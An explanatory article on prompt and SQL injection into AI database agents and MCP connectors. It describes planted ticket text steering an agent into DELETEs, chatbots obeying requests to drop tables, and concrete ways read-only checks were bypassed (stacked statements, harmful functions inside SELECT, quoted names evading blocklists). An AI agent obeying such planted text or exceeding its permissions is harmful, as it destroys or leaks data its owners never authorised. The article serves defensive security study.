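# Command injection into AI database and query tools

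## How a language model comes to run commands on a company database

Command injection into AI query tools is a security problem in which a language model with access to a company's database reads text written by an outsider, and the database then runs a command its owner never wanted. The command may delete records, alter them, or reveal them to someone unauthorized. This can happen because companies now let models write and run queries on their data, and much of that data is text typed by customers and other strangers.

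### Databases, SQL and text-to-SQL

A database is a store of records. In a relational database, the usual type in business, the records sit in tables, where each row describes one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one property, such as its date. The schema is the list of tables and columns. A data warehouse is a database for analysis. A company copies data into it from its shop, billing system and support desk so that analysts can query all of it together. Snowflake, Databricks and Google's BigQuery are well-known commercial examples. A pipeline is a chain of programs that moves or transforms data on a schedule or as new rows arrive, usually with nobody watching.

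People and programs send commands to a relational database in SQL. SELECT reads rows without changing them, but it can disclose a great deal. UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE and DROP are destructive statements. UPDATE overwrites values, and DELETE removes the rows selected by its WHERE clause, or all rows if it has none. TRUNCATE empties a table, while DROP removes the whole table, including its structure. Every query runs under a role, the database identity that determines what the query may read and change.

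Most employees do not write SQL, and text-to-SQL systems exist to spare them from learning it. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, give a small example. Someone asks how many orders were placed in 2023, and the system, which has a description of the Orders table, produces:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;`

Formally, the system looks for the query Q with the highest probability Pr(Q | q, S), where q is the question and S is the schema. The query counts as correct if its result matches what the question meant. The formula has no term for who is asking or whether that person may run the query, so something else has to check permission.

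### The text-to-SQL loop

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Words Become SQL*, describe how developers typically build such a system with LangChain or LlamaIndex, two open-source frameworks for connecting models to other software:

1. A program fills in a prompt template, a fixed text that casts the model as a database expert and sets out four fields: question, query, result, answer. The program replaces one placeholder with descriptions of the tables and another with the user's question.
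2. The model receives the whole text and continues it with an SQL query.
3. The program cuts the query out of the model's output and sends it to the database, which runs it.
4. The program appends the resulting rows to the same prompt and calls the model again.
5. The model fills in the answer field, for instance with a sentence giving the day's total sales.

Text written by other people enters this loop at two points, as the question in step 1 and as the rows in step 4. The model has no direct access to the database. Ordinary code runs the query in step 3, so either that code or the database can check the query first. In many applications neither does, and the framework runs whatever SQL the model writes.

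When an application runs exactly one query per question, the model writes that query before any rows come back. A misleading sentence in a database row can therefore distort the answer but cannot cause another query. Pedro and colleagues noted that attacks requiring a second query, written after the model had read the planted text, did not apply to Na2SQL, an open-source application that works this way.

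### Agents, query tools and connectors

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets the model choose the next action after each result. One possible action is to call a query tool, a function that runs a database query. The model outputs the tool's name and the SQL text. The surrounding software then runs the query and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step.

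Agents work in several steps because real company databases can have more than a thousand columns and a first query is often wrong. Dave and colleagues describe agents that inspect the schema, try exploratory queries, examine the results and repair their own errors. *Cortex Agents*, Snowflake's documentation for its agent platform, describes the same cycle, in which the agent plans, uses tools and reflects on what the tools returned, repeating these steps as often as needed within one request. This matters for security because rows from the first query are part of the model's input when it writes the second.

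The connector is the software between the model and the database. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to models. An MCP client, such as a chat application, connects to an MCP server, which holds the tools, and retrieves each tool's name, description and inputs. The client passes these to its model, and when the model picks a tool, the client sends the call to the server. A server can also label a tool as read-only or destructive. In Snowflake's implementation, these labels are only hints to the client, and the company does not check that they match what the tool does.

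### Where Snowflake lets a model act on data

Several services can reach a single Snowflake warehouse. One of them, Cortex Analyst, turns a question into SQL using a semantic view, which describes the tables in business terms such as "total revenue". The query then runs in the customer's warehouse under the customer's access rules. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst* page, the service has no access to the results of earlier queries. Users therefore cannot ask about "the second product" in a list they have just received, but this limit also prevents text in the tables those queries read from reaching the model that writes the next query.

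Cortex Agents used to rely on Cortex Analyst to write SQL. Since April 2026, an agent has written the SQL itself from the same semantic views and run it through a query tool, a change announced in Snowflake's *Improved SQL generation in Cortex Agents* (2026). Since August, Snowflake (2026) has recommended that customers move from Cortex Analyst to Cortex Agents, which it says give better answers, though existing applications keep working. Customers who move also adopt a design in which the model reads query results before it decides what to do next.

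Cortex Code, which Snowflake now calls CoCo, is a coding agent for engineers. It runs in the browser, as a desktop program and on the command line, where it can run shell commands and execute SQL directly against the warehouse. A hosted version lets other programs call the same set of tools, including from a scheduled task. According to Snowflake's *Coding Agent* page, the hosted version's SQL tool can run only SELECT and SHOW, a command that lists objects, although the tool can also write to file storage. By default, the agent waits for a person's approval before it uses a tool that can change anything. Nobody is there to approve actions during a scheduled task, so its owner has to switch the approvals off. Snowflake tells owners who do this to make sure first that every input to the run is trusted, which is impossible for a job that reads customers' messages.

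Snowflake also runs an MCP server, which Snowflake (2025) released for general use in November 2025. Outside clients such as Claude or ChatGPT can use it to reach Cortex Analyst, Cortex Agents and a plain SQL execution tool. The SQL tool runs queries under the caller's role. If the tool's read-only mode is off and the account's administrator has not forced it on, a caller whose role has the right privileges can insert, update and delete rows. Snowflake notes that results leave its platform and go to the client and, through the client, to the company that supplies the client's model.

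In the last group, a query calls a model, rather than a model running a query. Snowflake offers AI functions that an analyst can use in ordinary SQL and apply to every row of a table. AI_COMPLETE sends a prompt to a model and returns free text. AI_CLASSIFY sorts text into categories that the caller has listed, according to Snowflake's *AI_CLASSIFY* page. Neither function gives the model a tool for running queries. The output goes into a column, and any danger comes from what the next program does with that column.

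Rival platforms have close counterparts. Databricks has a chat product for data called Genie, and the analytics software company Omni treats the `ai_classify` function in Databricks and `AI.CLASSIFY` in BigQuery as equivalents of Snowflake's classifier.

### A pipeline that reads customers' tickets

These conditions are likely to combine in support tickets, which strangers write and companies want sorted quickly. Snowflake (2026) published a pipeline for sorting them in September. Tickets from email, web forms and phone calls go into one table. AI functions transcribe the calls, categorize each ticket, score the customer's mood from −1 to +1 and recommend an action. New tickets go through all of these steps automatically within about an hour.

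In the code that Cha-Earley gives in *AI-Powered Support Operations with Cortex AI Functions & Dynamic Tables*, the prompt for the mood score is a one-line instruction with the customer's text joined directly to its end, so the model receives the company's words and the customer's words as one string. The code limits its outputs, however. The category comes from a fixed list of five, including "Feature Request" and "General Inquiry", and any mood score that is not a number is discarded. The prompt for the recommendation contains only the category and the score, not the ticket. Nothing in the pipeline deletes anything, and Cha-Earley advises readers to treat the recommendations as suggestions.

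A less careful company might build on this design with a pipeline that runs every night. A model labels each new ticket, and an agent then removes duplicates, since customers who get no reply tend to write again. The agent uses the SQL execution tool of Snowflake's MCP server, with read-only mode off and a role that lets it delete tickets, which it needs to do to remove duplicates. During the day, support staff can question the same agent in a chat window. The tickets are untrusted text, meaning text whose author has no right to command the system. A label, a ticket or a chat message can each lead to an unwanted DELETE.

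### The label route

Suppose an engineer finds the five categories too coarse and has AI_COMPLETE write a short label for each ticket instead. A clean-up program then goes through the labels one at a time, flags the duplicates under each and deletes them. It builds each query by pasting the label between quotation marks:

`"DELETE FROM tickets WHERE is_duplicate = TRUE AND label = '" + label + "'"`

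This works with the label *Billing* but fails with *Can't log in*, because the apostrophe closes the quotation early. The database takes *Can* as the label, tries to read the remaining letters as SQL and reports an error. The error is accidental, but it shows that part of a label can end up outside the quotation marks, where the database treats it as part of the command. The right characters after the apostrophe would make the query valid again and make its condition match every ticket in the table.

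In SQL injection, input that the programmer meant as data changes the structure of a query and so acts as a command. The attack and its remedy are both much older than language models. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder and sends the input separately, so the database never interprets the input as SQL.

The new element is the model, which writes the label based on the customer's ticket. An attacker therefore has to word the ticket so that the model includes the harmful characters in its output. AI_COMPLETE makes this possible because it returns free text. With AI_CLASSIFY and a fixed list, a customer could at worst make the model choose the wrong category.

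### The ticket route

Here the agent replaces the clean-up program. It reads the day's tickets with a SELECT, compares them with older ones and sends a DELETE for each duplicate. One ticket contains an ordinary complaint, followed by a sentence telling whoever processes it that all earlier tickets about billing are duplicates and should be deleted. If the model takes this as an instruction, it writes a DELETE that removes them.

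The ticket contains no SQL and no stray apostrophe. The resulting query is well formed, comes through the proper tool, and runs under a role authorized to delete tickets. A placeholder would not have helped, because the agent writes the whole query.

Prompt injection is text that a language model reads as data but follows as an instruction. Pedro and colleagues call it prompt-to-SQL injection when it results in a harmful database query. They give the example of a job board with a chatbot that searches the advertisements. A dishonest recruiter hides a sentence in one advertisement telling the assistant to answer that there are no jobs. When a visitor asks for the five newest postings, the model writes a correct SELECT query, but the results include the hidden sentence, and the assistant tells the visitor that there are no jobs. Here the only harm is a false answer, but if the assistant also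 had a tool that could write to the database, a planted sentence could lead to deletions.

### The chat route

Finally, a user can simply ask the agent to delete last year's tickets. The model writes the DELETE statement and the software runs it. In the simplest case that Pedro and colleagues describe, a user asks a chatbot to drop the table of users, and it does. Developers often add a rule to the prompt template that forbids destructive statements, but the same researchers showed that a user's message can override it.

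A request of this kind is an injection when the person typing it has no right to perform the action and the application runs the query anyway. Whether the query runs depends largely on whose permissions it uses. A support manager who has the right to delete old tickets and asks the tool to do so is not attacking the system, though the deletion may be unwise.

When an attacker types to the model, as here, the injection is direct. In a stored injection, the attacker plants text that the model reads later, as in the ticket route and in any deliberate attack through the label. Pedro and colleagues, like many other researchers, call this "indirect". The difference matters because a company can decide who uses its chat window, but a support form is useful only if strangers can write in it. Snowflake has begun to treat stored text as a threat. In May 2026 it extended its injection filter to Cortex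 Agents, where it looks for injected instructions, including those that reach the model through its tools (Snowflake 2026).

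## The argument that prompts cannot be cleaned as SQL inputs can

A placeholder reliably protects a query from a label like *Can't log in*. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) argues that prompts will probably never have equally reliable protection. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The argument is theoretical, and judging it requires an exact definition of an injected command.

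### A definition based on the parse tree

Before a database runs a query, its parser uses the grammar of SQL to break the text into a parse tree of nested units. The whole statement is the root, clauses and conditions are branches, and single words, numbers and symbols are leaves. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) used this tree to give the first formal definition of command injection. Under that definition, input is safe if it fills exactly one unit of the tree and the programmer allows input to be a unit of that kind.

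Take a program that counts the tickets with a given label:

`"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM tickets WHERE label = '" + label + "'"`

With the label *Billing*, the condition after WHERE has this tree:

```
condition
├── column      label
├── operator    =
└── string
    ├── '
    ├── text    Billing      (the input)
    └── '
```

The input is a single leaf. Now suppose that the label is the odd text `Billing' OR label = 'Refunds`. The finished query is valid, but it counts two kinds of ticket instead of one:

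`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM tickets WHERE label = 'Billing' OR label = 'Refunds'`

```
condition
├── condition   label = 'Billing'
├── OR
└── condition   label = 'Refunds'
```

Here the input starts inside the first string and ends inside the second. The smallest unit that contains all of it is the entire condition, which also contains the programmer's text. No unit consists of only the input, so this is an injection, though a harmless one.

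In formal terms, an application P takes inputs i₁, …, iₙ, may filter each of them, and joins the results to constant strings to make a query q. The programmer chooses a set U of grammatical categories that input may belong to, such as "number" or "text inside a string". The query q is an injection attack if two conditions hold:

1. q has a valid parse tree.
2. At least one filtered input in q is not the complete text of a unit whose category is in U.

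*Can't log in* fails the first condition because the database rejects the resulting query, so it is an error rather than an attack. The second condition depends on an input's position in the tree, not its wording. A label that reads *drop table tickets* is harmless between its quotation marks because the parser treats the whole phrase as text. A filter that blocked the word "drop" would therefore reject harmless labels and miss the odd label above.

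Su and Wassermann turned the definition into a program called SQLCheck. It puts random four-letter markers around every input and lets a query through only if the marked parts fit the permitted grammar. They proved that this method allows exactly those valid queries that are not attacks under the definition. They tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. In each language, it blocked all 18,424 attack attempts and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, taking about three milliseconds per query. However, the attacks came from existing lists and were not designed to defeat SQLCheck.

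### How a parameterised query keeps data in its place

Most programs do not need such a checker, because they can use a parameterised query, which is a query with placeholders:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM tickets WHERE label = ?`

The database parses this text before it uses the label, so the label can only fill the leaf reserved for it and cannot change the shape of the tree. Given the odd label, the database searches for tickets whose label is literally `Billing' OR label = 'Refunds`, finds none and returns zero. The label *Can't log in* also works correctly.

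An older remedy is escaping, which rewrites risky characters so that the parser treats them as text. In SQL, a program usually does this by doubling each apostrophe. Escaping is easier to get wrong. Su and Wassermann describe an online shop page that doubled every apostrophe but also inserted one input into a numeric comparison. Numbers have no quotation marks around them, so an attacker could add a condition without using an apostrophe.

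A placeholder in a parameterised query can stand for a value but not for a condition or a command, so someone other than the person supplying the value must write the rest of the query. Su and Wassermann noted that parameterised queries do not help applications that accept queries or parts of queries as input. Their example was Bugzilla, a bug-tracking system that stores users' search conditions for later use.

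### When the model writes the whole query

The agent that removes duplicate tickets is an extreme case of such an application. It sends the model's output to the database unchanged, so the query has no constant strings to represent what the programmer wanted. The entire query is "input", from the root of the tree down.

Everything then depends on U. If U includes whole statements of every kind, no query is ever an attack. If it includes no whole statements, every query is one. The programmer can also allow SELECT and exclude DELETE, which is a sensible rule for a tool that only needs to read. But the clean-up agent has to delete tickets, and its statements may look like this:

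`DELETE FROM tickets WHERE id = 4182`

The parse tree is the same whether ticket 4182 is a real duplicate or a customer's only complaint, which the model selected because of a sentence in somebody else's ticket.

A better definition does not solve this. In *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), Ray and Ligatti found that the parse-tree test was flawed even for ordinary programs. A call to a database function can pass the test because it is a single unit, even though it makes the database do something. The test also raises a false alarm when a program joins two harmless inputs into one file name, because neither input fills the whole string. They proposed that an attack occurs when a character copied from untrusted input ends up outside a finished value, such as a number or quoted text.

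This works better for programs that copy their input than for models, which rewrite it. A malicious ticket may prompt a DELETE that contains the word *billing* from the ticket, safely inside quotation marks, while the model supplies the command itself. Ray and Ligatti anticipated programs that transform input and described two broader tests. One treats a character as untrusted if the program computed it from untrusted input. A model computes each word of a query from everything in its prompt, so this test would flag every query written after the model had read a ticket. The other test looks for cases where different untrusted input would have led to different commands. But a company that uses an agent to find duplicate tickets wants the agent's commands to depend on what the tickets say. Ray and Ligatti warned that this test also flags harmless programs, such as one that adds a currency conversion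 to a query when the user asks for it.

### Why a prompt has no equivalent of escaping

A company cannot tell from the finished query whether anyone wanted it, so it might try to clean the text before the model reads it. David C argues that this cannot work as it does for SQL inputs. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025), a paper on controlling how data moves through databases, makes the same argument more briefly.

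The argument begins with SQL, where cleaning works because the language has a parser with fixed rules. According to Summers and colleagues, syntactic remedies such as escaping are therefore sufficient, but the online shop shows that this holds only when programmers apply the right remedy in the right place. Having a remedy was not enough in practice. David C puts the peak of SQL injection attacks at around 2010, more than ten years after they were first described, and attributes the later decline to better defaults and better approaches.

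The argument's central premise is that a language model has no rules like SQL's for separating data from commands. The model receives the company's instructions and the customer's ticket as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and predicts the next token. No character marks where data ends and a command begins, so there is no such character to double or remove. A filter could look for known phrases, but an attacker can keep rewording a request to avoid them.

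One objection is that developers can train a model to distinguish instructions from data. *IH-Challenge* (2026) presents a dataset for training advanced models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) goes further. It puts each instruction and each piece of data in a labelled block with its own identifier, and trains the model to act only when an explicit call names the instruction and the data to use. Such training can make attacks fail more often, but it does not guarantee that input will be treated only as data, as a placeholder in an SQL query does.

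Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that training can never provide one. Their theorem covers models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same way. Such a model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the word "delete" gets the same embedding whether the company or a customer wrote it. The proof has three parts:

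- **Origin.** Suppose that half of the text comes from each source. The best possible guess about the source, based on the model's internal numbers, is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the numbers for trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. At 0.9, the guess is wrong 5% of the time.
- **Influence.** Untrusted text affects the part of the model that decides whether to use a tool. A model that ignored the text entirely could not answer questions about it.
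- **Coverage.** Training includes a finite number of examples, while an attacker can express the same content in an unlimited number of ways, for instance by changing the spelling or the language.

Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that it will make the same decision about a tool when someone encodes the same content differently. The proof shows less than the word "impossible" suggests. Nobody can guarantee that the model will correctly handle a phrasing that was missing from its training, but it still may. The researchers also assume that trusted and untrusted text overlap deep inside the model. Even a consistent model may not resist injection, since it could obey a planted request to delete tickets however the request was spelled. In the researchers' own small experiment, two models refused the harmful request every time across five kinds of injection,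 although the wording and length of their answers changed.

The theorem does not cover models that give instructions and data different embeddings from the first layer on. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE, an early design of this kind. The missing boundary therefore comes from how developers usually build language models, and later designs could change it.

Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would need a rule for deciding which is which. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, lists defining the two among the open problems. Agents often have to follow instructions they find in data, such as a web page that explains how to use a service. In a data warehouse, a note beside a column might say that amounts are in cents and need dividing by 100, and an agent that ignored it would report the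 wrong revenue. A customer who writes "please close my earlier ticket" is also giving an instruction, which the support desk probably wants to follow.

Text can also do damage without containing an instruction. If a customer falsely writes that a ticket duplicates one from Monday, an agent that treats the claim purely as information may still delete the wrong ticket. The position paper makes the general point that hostile data can still corrupt what an agent passes to its tools.

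David C concludes from the missing boundary that companies can make prompt injection less likely and less harmful but should not expect to eliminate it. Protection can also come from outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and having ordinary software check every action against a written policy, much as an operating system restricts a program. Summers and colleagues want the database to enforce rules about where data may go, including one that keeps uncleaned text out of prompts.

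David C recommends safeguards outside the model too, so this reply narrows the conclusion without refuting it. A database can still reject a DELETE even though a company cannot reliably clean the prompt. The hard part is then writing the policy. A rule that allows the agent to delete only duplicates is of little use if the agent also decides what counts as a duplicate.

Limits on an agent's privileges and tools also determine how much harm an attack can do. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), SQL injection usually affects only the database, whereas prompt injection can reach whatever the application's privileges and tools allow. If an agent can only run queries, its database role limits the damage. An agent that can also send email could pass the query results to an outsider.

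### A plain request and the confused deputy

A visitor to a support chat might simply ask it to drop the table of tickets, with no trick or hidden text. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, reports that requests to drop a table or change records succeeded in all 20 attempts on a chatbot using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether the chatbot could run one query or several.

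Checking the parse tree doesn't catch this request, because the DROP statement is well formed. Even a model trained to separate instructions from data perfectly would still carry it out, since it arrives in the chat window, where instructions belong. An administrator could type exactly the same words, and the only difference between the two users is that the administrator has the right to drop the table.

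The visitor succeeds by using the chatbot's database permissions. In the experiment by Pedro and colleagues, the chatbot's connection could run any type of statement on every table. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) discusses this experiment and describes the model as a go-between in such attacks. The model carries an outsider's influence to a component that trusts its output, but it usually does not create the underlying weakness.

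A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its home directory, so it had permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

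The code that wrote the output had been correct until the company gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy argues that checking file names would not have been a good fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had a legitimate reason to write there. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to show which one it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file and did not have one.

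For the support chat, the nearest equivalent is to run each query under the role of the person asking. The database then runs the administrator's request and rejects the visitor's, however the visitor words it.

This is not enough for a stored injection. Suppose a support manager, whose role can delete tickets, asks the agent to summarize the day's complaints. A customer has planted a request in one ticket, and the model writes a DELETE statement. The database runs it because the manager's role permits it, although the manager asked only for a summary. Like the compiler, the agent has used one person's authority to do what another wanted. A programmer could rewrite the compiler to state whose authority it was using for each file, but a model cannot do this reliably because it may not distinguish the manager's request from the customer's. David C therefore calls language models "inherently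 confusable" deputies.

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, after reading the planted ticket, the manager's agent could do only what the customer who wrote it could do, and customers cannot delete other people's tickets. The rule would also interfere with the nightly clean-up, because that agent has to read customers' tickets to find the duplicates and would then no longer be allowed to delete any.

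## Flaws found by auditing database connectors

An agent that only answers questions does not need to change data, so many connectors have a read-only mode that refuses any query that would. Researchers who audit the code of these connectors keep finding queries that get past this mode. It should still be easier to enforce than a rule like "delete only duplicates", because it does not depend on the content of any ticket.

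In a code audit, a researcher reads a program, looks for input that breaks its rules, and usually tests that input on a private copy. A confirmed flaw often gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public catalogue of software flaws, and a severity score from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes these records and sometimes adds its own score.

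### A read-only transaction that callers could end

Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, released a reference connector for PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database, in November 2024. According to Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), the connector handled each call to its query tool in five steps:

1. It took an open database connection from a pool that different calls shared.
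2. It started a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as one unit, and PostgreSQL refuses all writes until a read-only transaction ends.
3. It ran the text of the query exactly as it had received it.
4. It sent ROLLBACK, which ends a transaction and discards any changes.
5. It put the connection back in the pool.

This stopped a plain attack. When the researchers sent a single statement that would have removed every table, PostgreSQL rejected it. The weakness was in step 3. The software library that passed the text to PostgreSQL accepted several statements at once, as long as semicolons separated them:

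`SELECT 1; SELECT 2`

This pair is harmless, but the first statement could instead end the transaction. PostgreSQL would then run the second statement without the read-only restriction, and the ROLLBACK in step 4 would come too late to undo it. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user asks the agent to run such a pair as part of a supposed database migration, and the demonstration ended with an empty database.

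Datadog calls this SQL injection, and the name fits Su and Wassermann's parse-tree test even though the tool exists to run any query it receives. The developers meant the input to be one complete statement, so input containing two statements fails the test. A program can detect this without knowing the intent behind the input.

The patch runs each query as a prepared statement, the database feature behind parameterised queries, only because PostgreSQL then accepts just one statement at a time. It uses no parameters, so the model can still write any query, but it cannot end the transaction and then add another command in the same call.

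Datadog also recommends a restricted database role, which would have prevented the deletion but not a second problem, caused by shared connections. A connection keeps its settings between calls, including the time limit on queries. After ending the transaction, a caller could set this limit to one millisecond. Any query that took longer on the same connection would then fail, even if it came from another user, until the connection had been idle for ten seconds. The patch therefore closes the connection after every call and opens a new one for the next.

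The patch was slow to reach users. A researcher first reported the flaw eight days after the connector's release. A Datadog engineer found it independently and sent Anthropic a report with a patch on April 1, 2025. Zed Industries, which maintained its own copy of the connector, received the patch on April 9 and released a corrected version that day. Anthropic corrected its source code on May 29 and archived the project, but left the flawed package on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. In August, npm still recorded 21,000 downloads of the package a week. Automated systems can download the same package many times, so this figure doesn't measure how many servers were running it, but it does show that people were still installing it after the project was archived.

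Other developers made the same assumption about the library. A connector from the database company Xata was meant to accept one statement but accepted several. Its maintainers removed the connector's code entirely after receiving a private report, according to the website Node.js Security.

### Four ways to enforce read-only mode

Developers have tried four main methods, often in combination. Each fails against a different class of query.

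| Method | How it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| First-word check | Accepts text that starts with a permitted word, such as SELECT | A second statement after the SELECT, or a SELECT that does more than read |
| Blocklist | Rejects text that contains a forbidden word | A harmful command missing from the list, or a forbidden name in another spelling |
| Full parsing | Builds the parse tree and accepts only permitted parts | A harmful function in a part of the tree that the program does not check |
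| Read-only transaction | Has the database refuse writes until the transaction ends | A statement that ends the transaction, or a harmful action that is not a write |

The simplest check looks only at a query's first word. ExecuteAutomation's open-source connector for several databases had a tool called `read_query` that accepted any text starting with "select". OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, describes two ways around this check. A caller could add a second statement after a semicolon, or use a single SELECT that called a harmful function.

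### How a SELECT can do harm

Working out the values that a SELECT returns can involve calling a function, and a function can do almost anything that its author programmed and the role allows. These two queries have the same structure:

`SELECT lower('Billing')`

`SELECT close_ticket(4182)`

PostgreSQL's built-in `lower` function converts text to lowercase. A company might have written `close_ticket` to mark a ticket as closed. A check that looks only at the statement type accepts calls to both. Ray and Ligatti found the same weakness in the parse-tree test.

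A read-only transaction would stop `close_ticket`, because PostgreSQL would refuse the write inside the function. It would not stop functions that do harm without writing to a table, such as PostgreSQL's built-in function for ending another user's session. Liran Tal, who reported the flaw in ExecuteAutomation's connector, started a query designed to run for five minutes and then ended it with a SELECT sent through the connector. An attacker could do this repeatedly to interrupt a company's work.

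A prepared statement does not help here either, since the query is a single valid statement. Node.js Security points out in its discussion of another PostgreSQL connector that database drivers do not analyse what a SELECT means, so they cannot distinguish a safe one from a dangerous one.

Neuron, a PHP framework for building agents, offered a MySQL tool that was meant only to read data. The tool checked the first word of each query and searched for forbidden words, but NVD's *CVE-2025-67509 Detail* explains that it missed the form of SELECT that saves its result as a file on the database server. An attacker could use this only if the database account had permission to write files and the server allowed writing in a useful place, such as a folder that a website serves to visitors. Version 2.8.12 fixed the flaw by adding four words to the blocklist, according to Miggo's *GHSA-j8g6-5gqc-mq36*.

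### Why blocklists keep failing

Adding words to a list of forbidden ones repairs a known hole, but an attacker needs only one harmful command that the developer forgot. Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* describes a read-only tool in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their MySQL databases. The tool rejected any text containing a forbidden phrase and accepted the rest if it began with a permitted word. Its connection to MySQL allowed more than one statement per call, so a harmful statement missing from the list could follow a permitted one.

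Sawicki sent a SELECT followed by a command that was not on the list, one that renames a table. The table was renamed, but the tool reported success and returned only the result of the SELECT. An agent that relied on such replies to check its work would not notice the change, although in the tests the next query did fail with an error that looked unrelated. Sawicki got the same result with three official releases, 4.0.6 to 4.0.8. The attack required ProxySQL's MCP feature to be on and the attacker to have access to it, and what the attack could change depended on the database account's privileges.

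The public records differ on which versions have this flaw. Sawicki gives 4.0.9 as the corrected release. MITRE's *CVE-2026-48774*, the official entry, lists versions from 3.0.6 up to but not including 3.0.9 as affected, and the range described in OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026) begins at 3.0.0. Sawicki's account deserves more weight because it reports tests of the 4.0 releases. A scanner that relied on the official range would not warn a company running version 4.0.7.

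Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company, published three bulletins about its open-source connectors within a week in September 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) concerns an incomplete blocklist in `postgres-mcp-server`. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* compares the code before and after the repair and identifies two kinds of omission:

- **The same action in another form.** The list included SET, the command that changes a database setting, and the program searched for it as a separate word. PostgreSQL also has a function that changes settings. Its name starts with the same three letters but continues, so the search did not match.
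- **The same name in another spelling.** PostgreSQL lets people put names in double quotation marks. The search missed some forbidden function names written this way.

The attack in this bulletin is a stored injection. Without needing access to the connector, an attacker can put SQL into content, such as a support ticket, that an authorized user later submits through it.

The same connector had a more dangerous gap. PostgreSQL's COPY command normally moves data between a table and a file, but one form of it sends the data to a program on the database server. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reports that the check in the default read-only mode allowed this form, so a query could run commands on the server's operating system. The attack worked only where a company ran PostgreSQL itself and had given the connector an administrator role or a specific permission to start programs, neither of which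 a connector needs if it can only read tickets.

Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws. It was released on June 25, about ten weeks before the first bulletin, so companies that updated promptly were protected before it was published. Even so, AWS calls a role with minimal privileges "the strongest control", because the database then restricts what any SQL it receives can do.

The third bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), covers the company's MySQL connector, where a statement containing a comment could get past the read-only check. AWS describes the connector's read-only mode as a "best-effort safeguard". MariaDB, the maker of a database closely related to MySQL, gives users of its own connector a similar warning and says that only the database account's privileges can guarantee read-only access. Turning on the "read-only" setting in either connector therefore may not prevent every write.

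### When the program reads the whole query

Full parsing avoids many of these problems. A program that builds the parse tree can count the statements, ignore comments, and compare function names after the parser has handled quotation marks. It can also use an allowlist to reject every function that isn't explicitly permitted, including those the developer has never heard of.

Postgres MCP Pro, another open-source connector, did all this in its restricted mode and ran the query in a read-only transaction as well. The remaining gap came from the many places where SQL allows a function. Both of these harmless queries return the numbers 1 to 3:

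`SELECT generate_series(1, 3)`

`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1, 3)`

The function appears where a column name usually goes in one query and in place of a table in the other, and the parser represents these as different kinds of unit. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function*, which credits George Chen with the finding, explains that the program did not check function names in the table position.

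The original report on GitHub describes a test with a PostgreSQL function that reads files from the server's disk. The connector blocked the function in the column position but ran it in the table position and returned the contents of a system file. The read-only transaction did not prevent this, because the function didn't write anything. Attempts to create a table still failed, so the attacker could disclose data but not change it. The test used an administrator role. PostgreSQL itself would have refused to run the function for a role without permission to read server files.

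OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 9.2. The researcher's email to the maintainers bounced and the project had no channel for security reports, so the details went into a public post. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* lists no corrected version as of early December 2026.

Langroid, a framework for building agents in Python, searched the query's text for the names of dangerous functions and then used a parser to confirm that the statement was a SELECT. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54760*, the search expected an opening bracket straight after the function's name, but PostgreSQL accepts other ways of writing the same call. Calls written in these ways got past the search, and the parser approved them because they were still SELECT statements. The developers had added the relevant entries after an earlier flaw to stop queries from reading server files, and OffSeq notes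 that the new spellings made this possible again. The parser could have supplied the function's name in a standard form, but Langroid used it only to check the type of statement.

Even a complete check of function names depends on knowing what each function does. *MCP database servers' "read-only mode" is a string check*, a review of three connectors' source code, rates one server's full parsing as the correct design but notes that some stored procedures still get around it. A stored procedure is a program kept inside the database, and its owner can set it to run with the owner's privileges instead of the caller's. The query's parse tree contains the procedure's name but not its contents.

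### Inputs other than the query

A connector can check the query carefully and still paste another input into it. The internet company Akamai used an AI-assisted tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and published flaws in three, each with a different cause.

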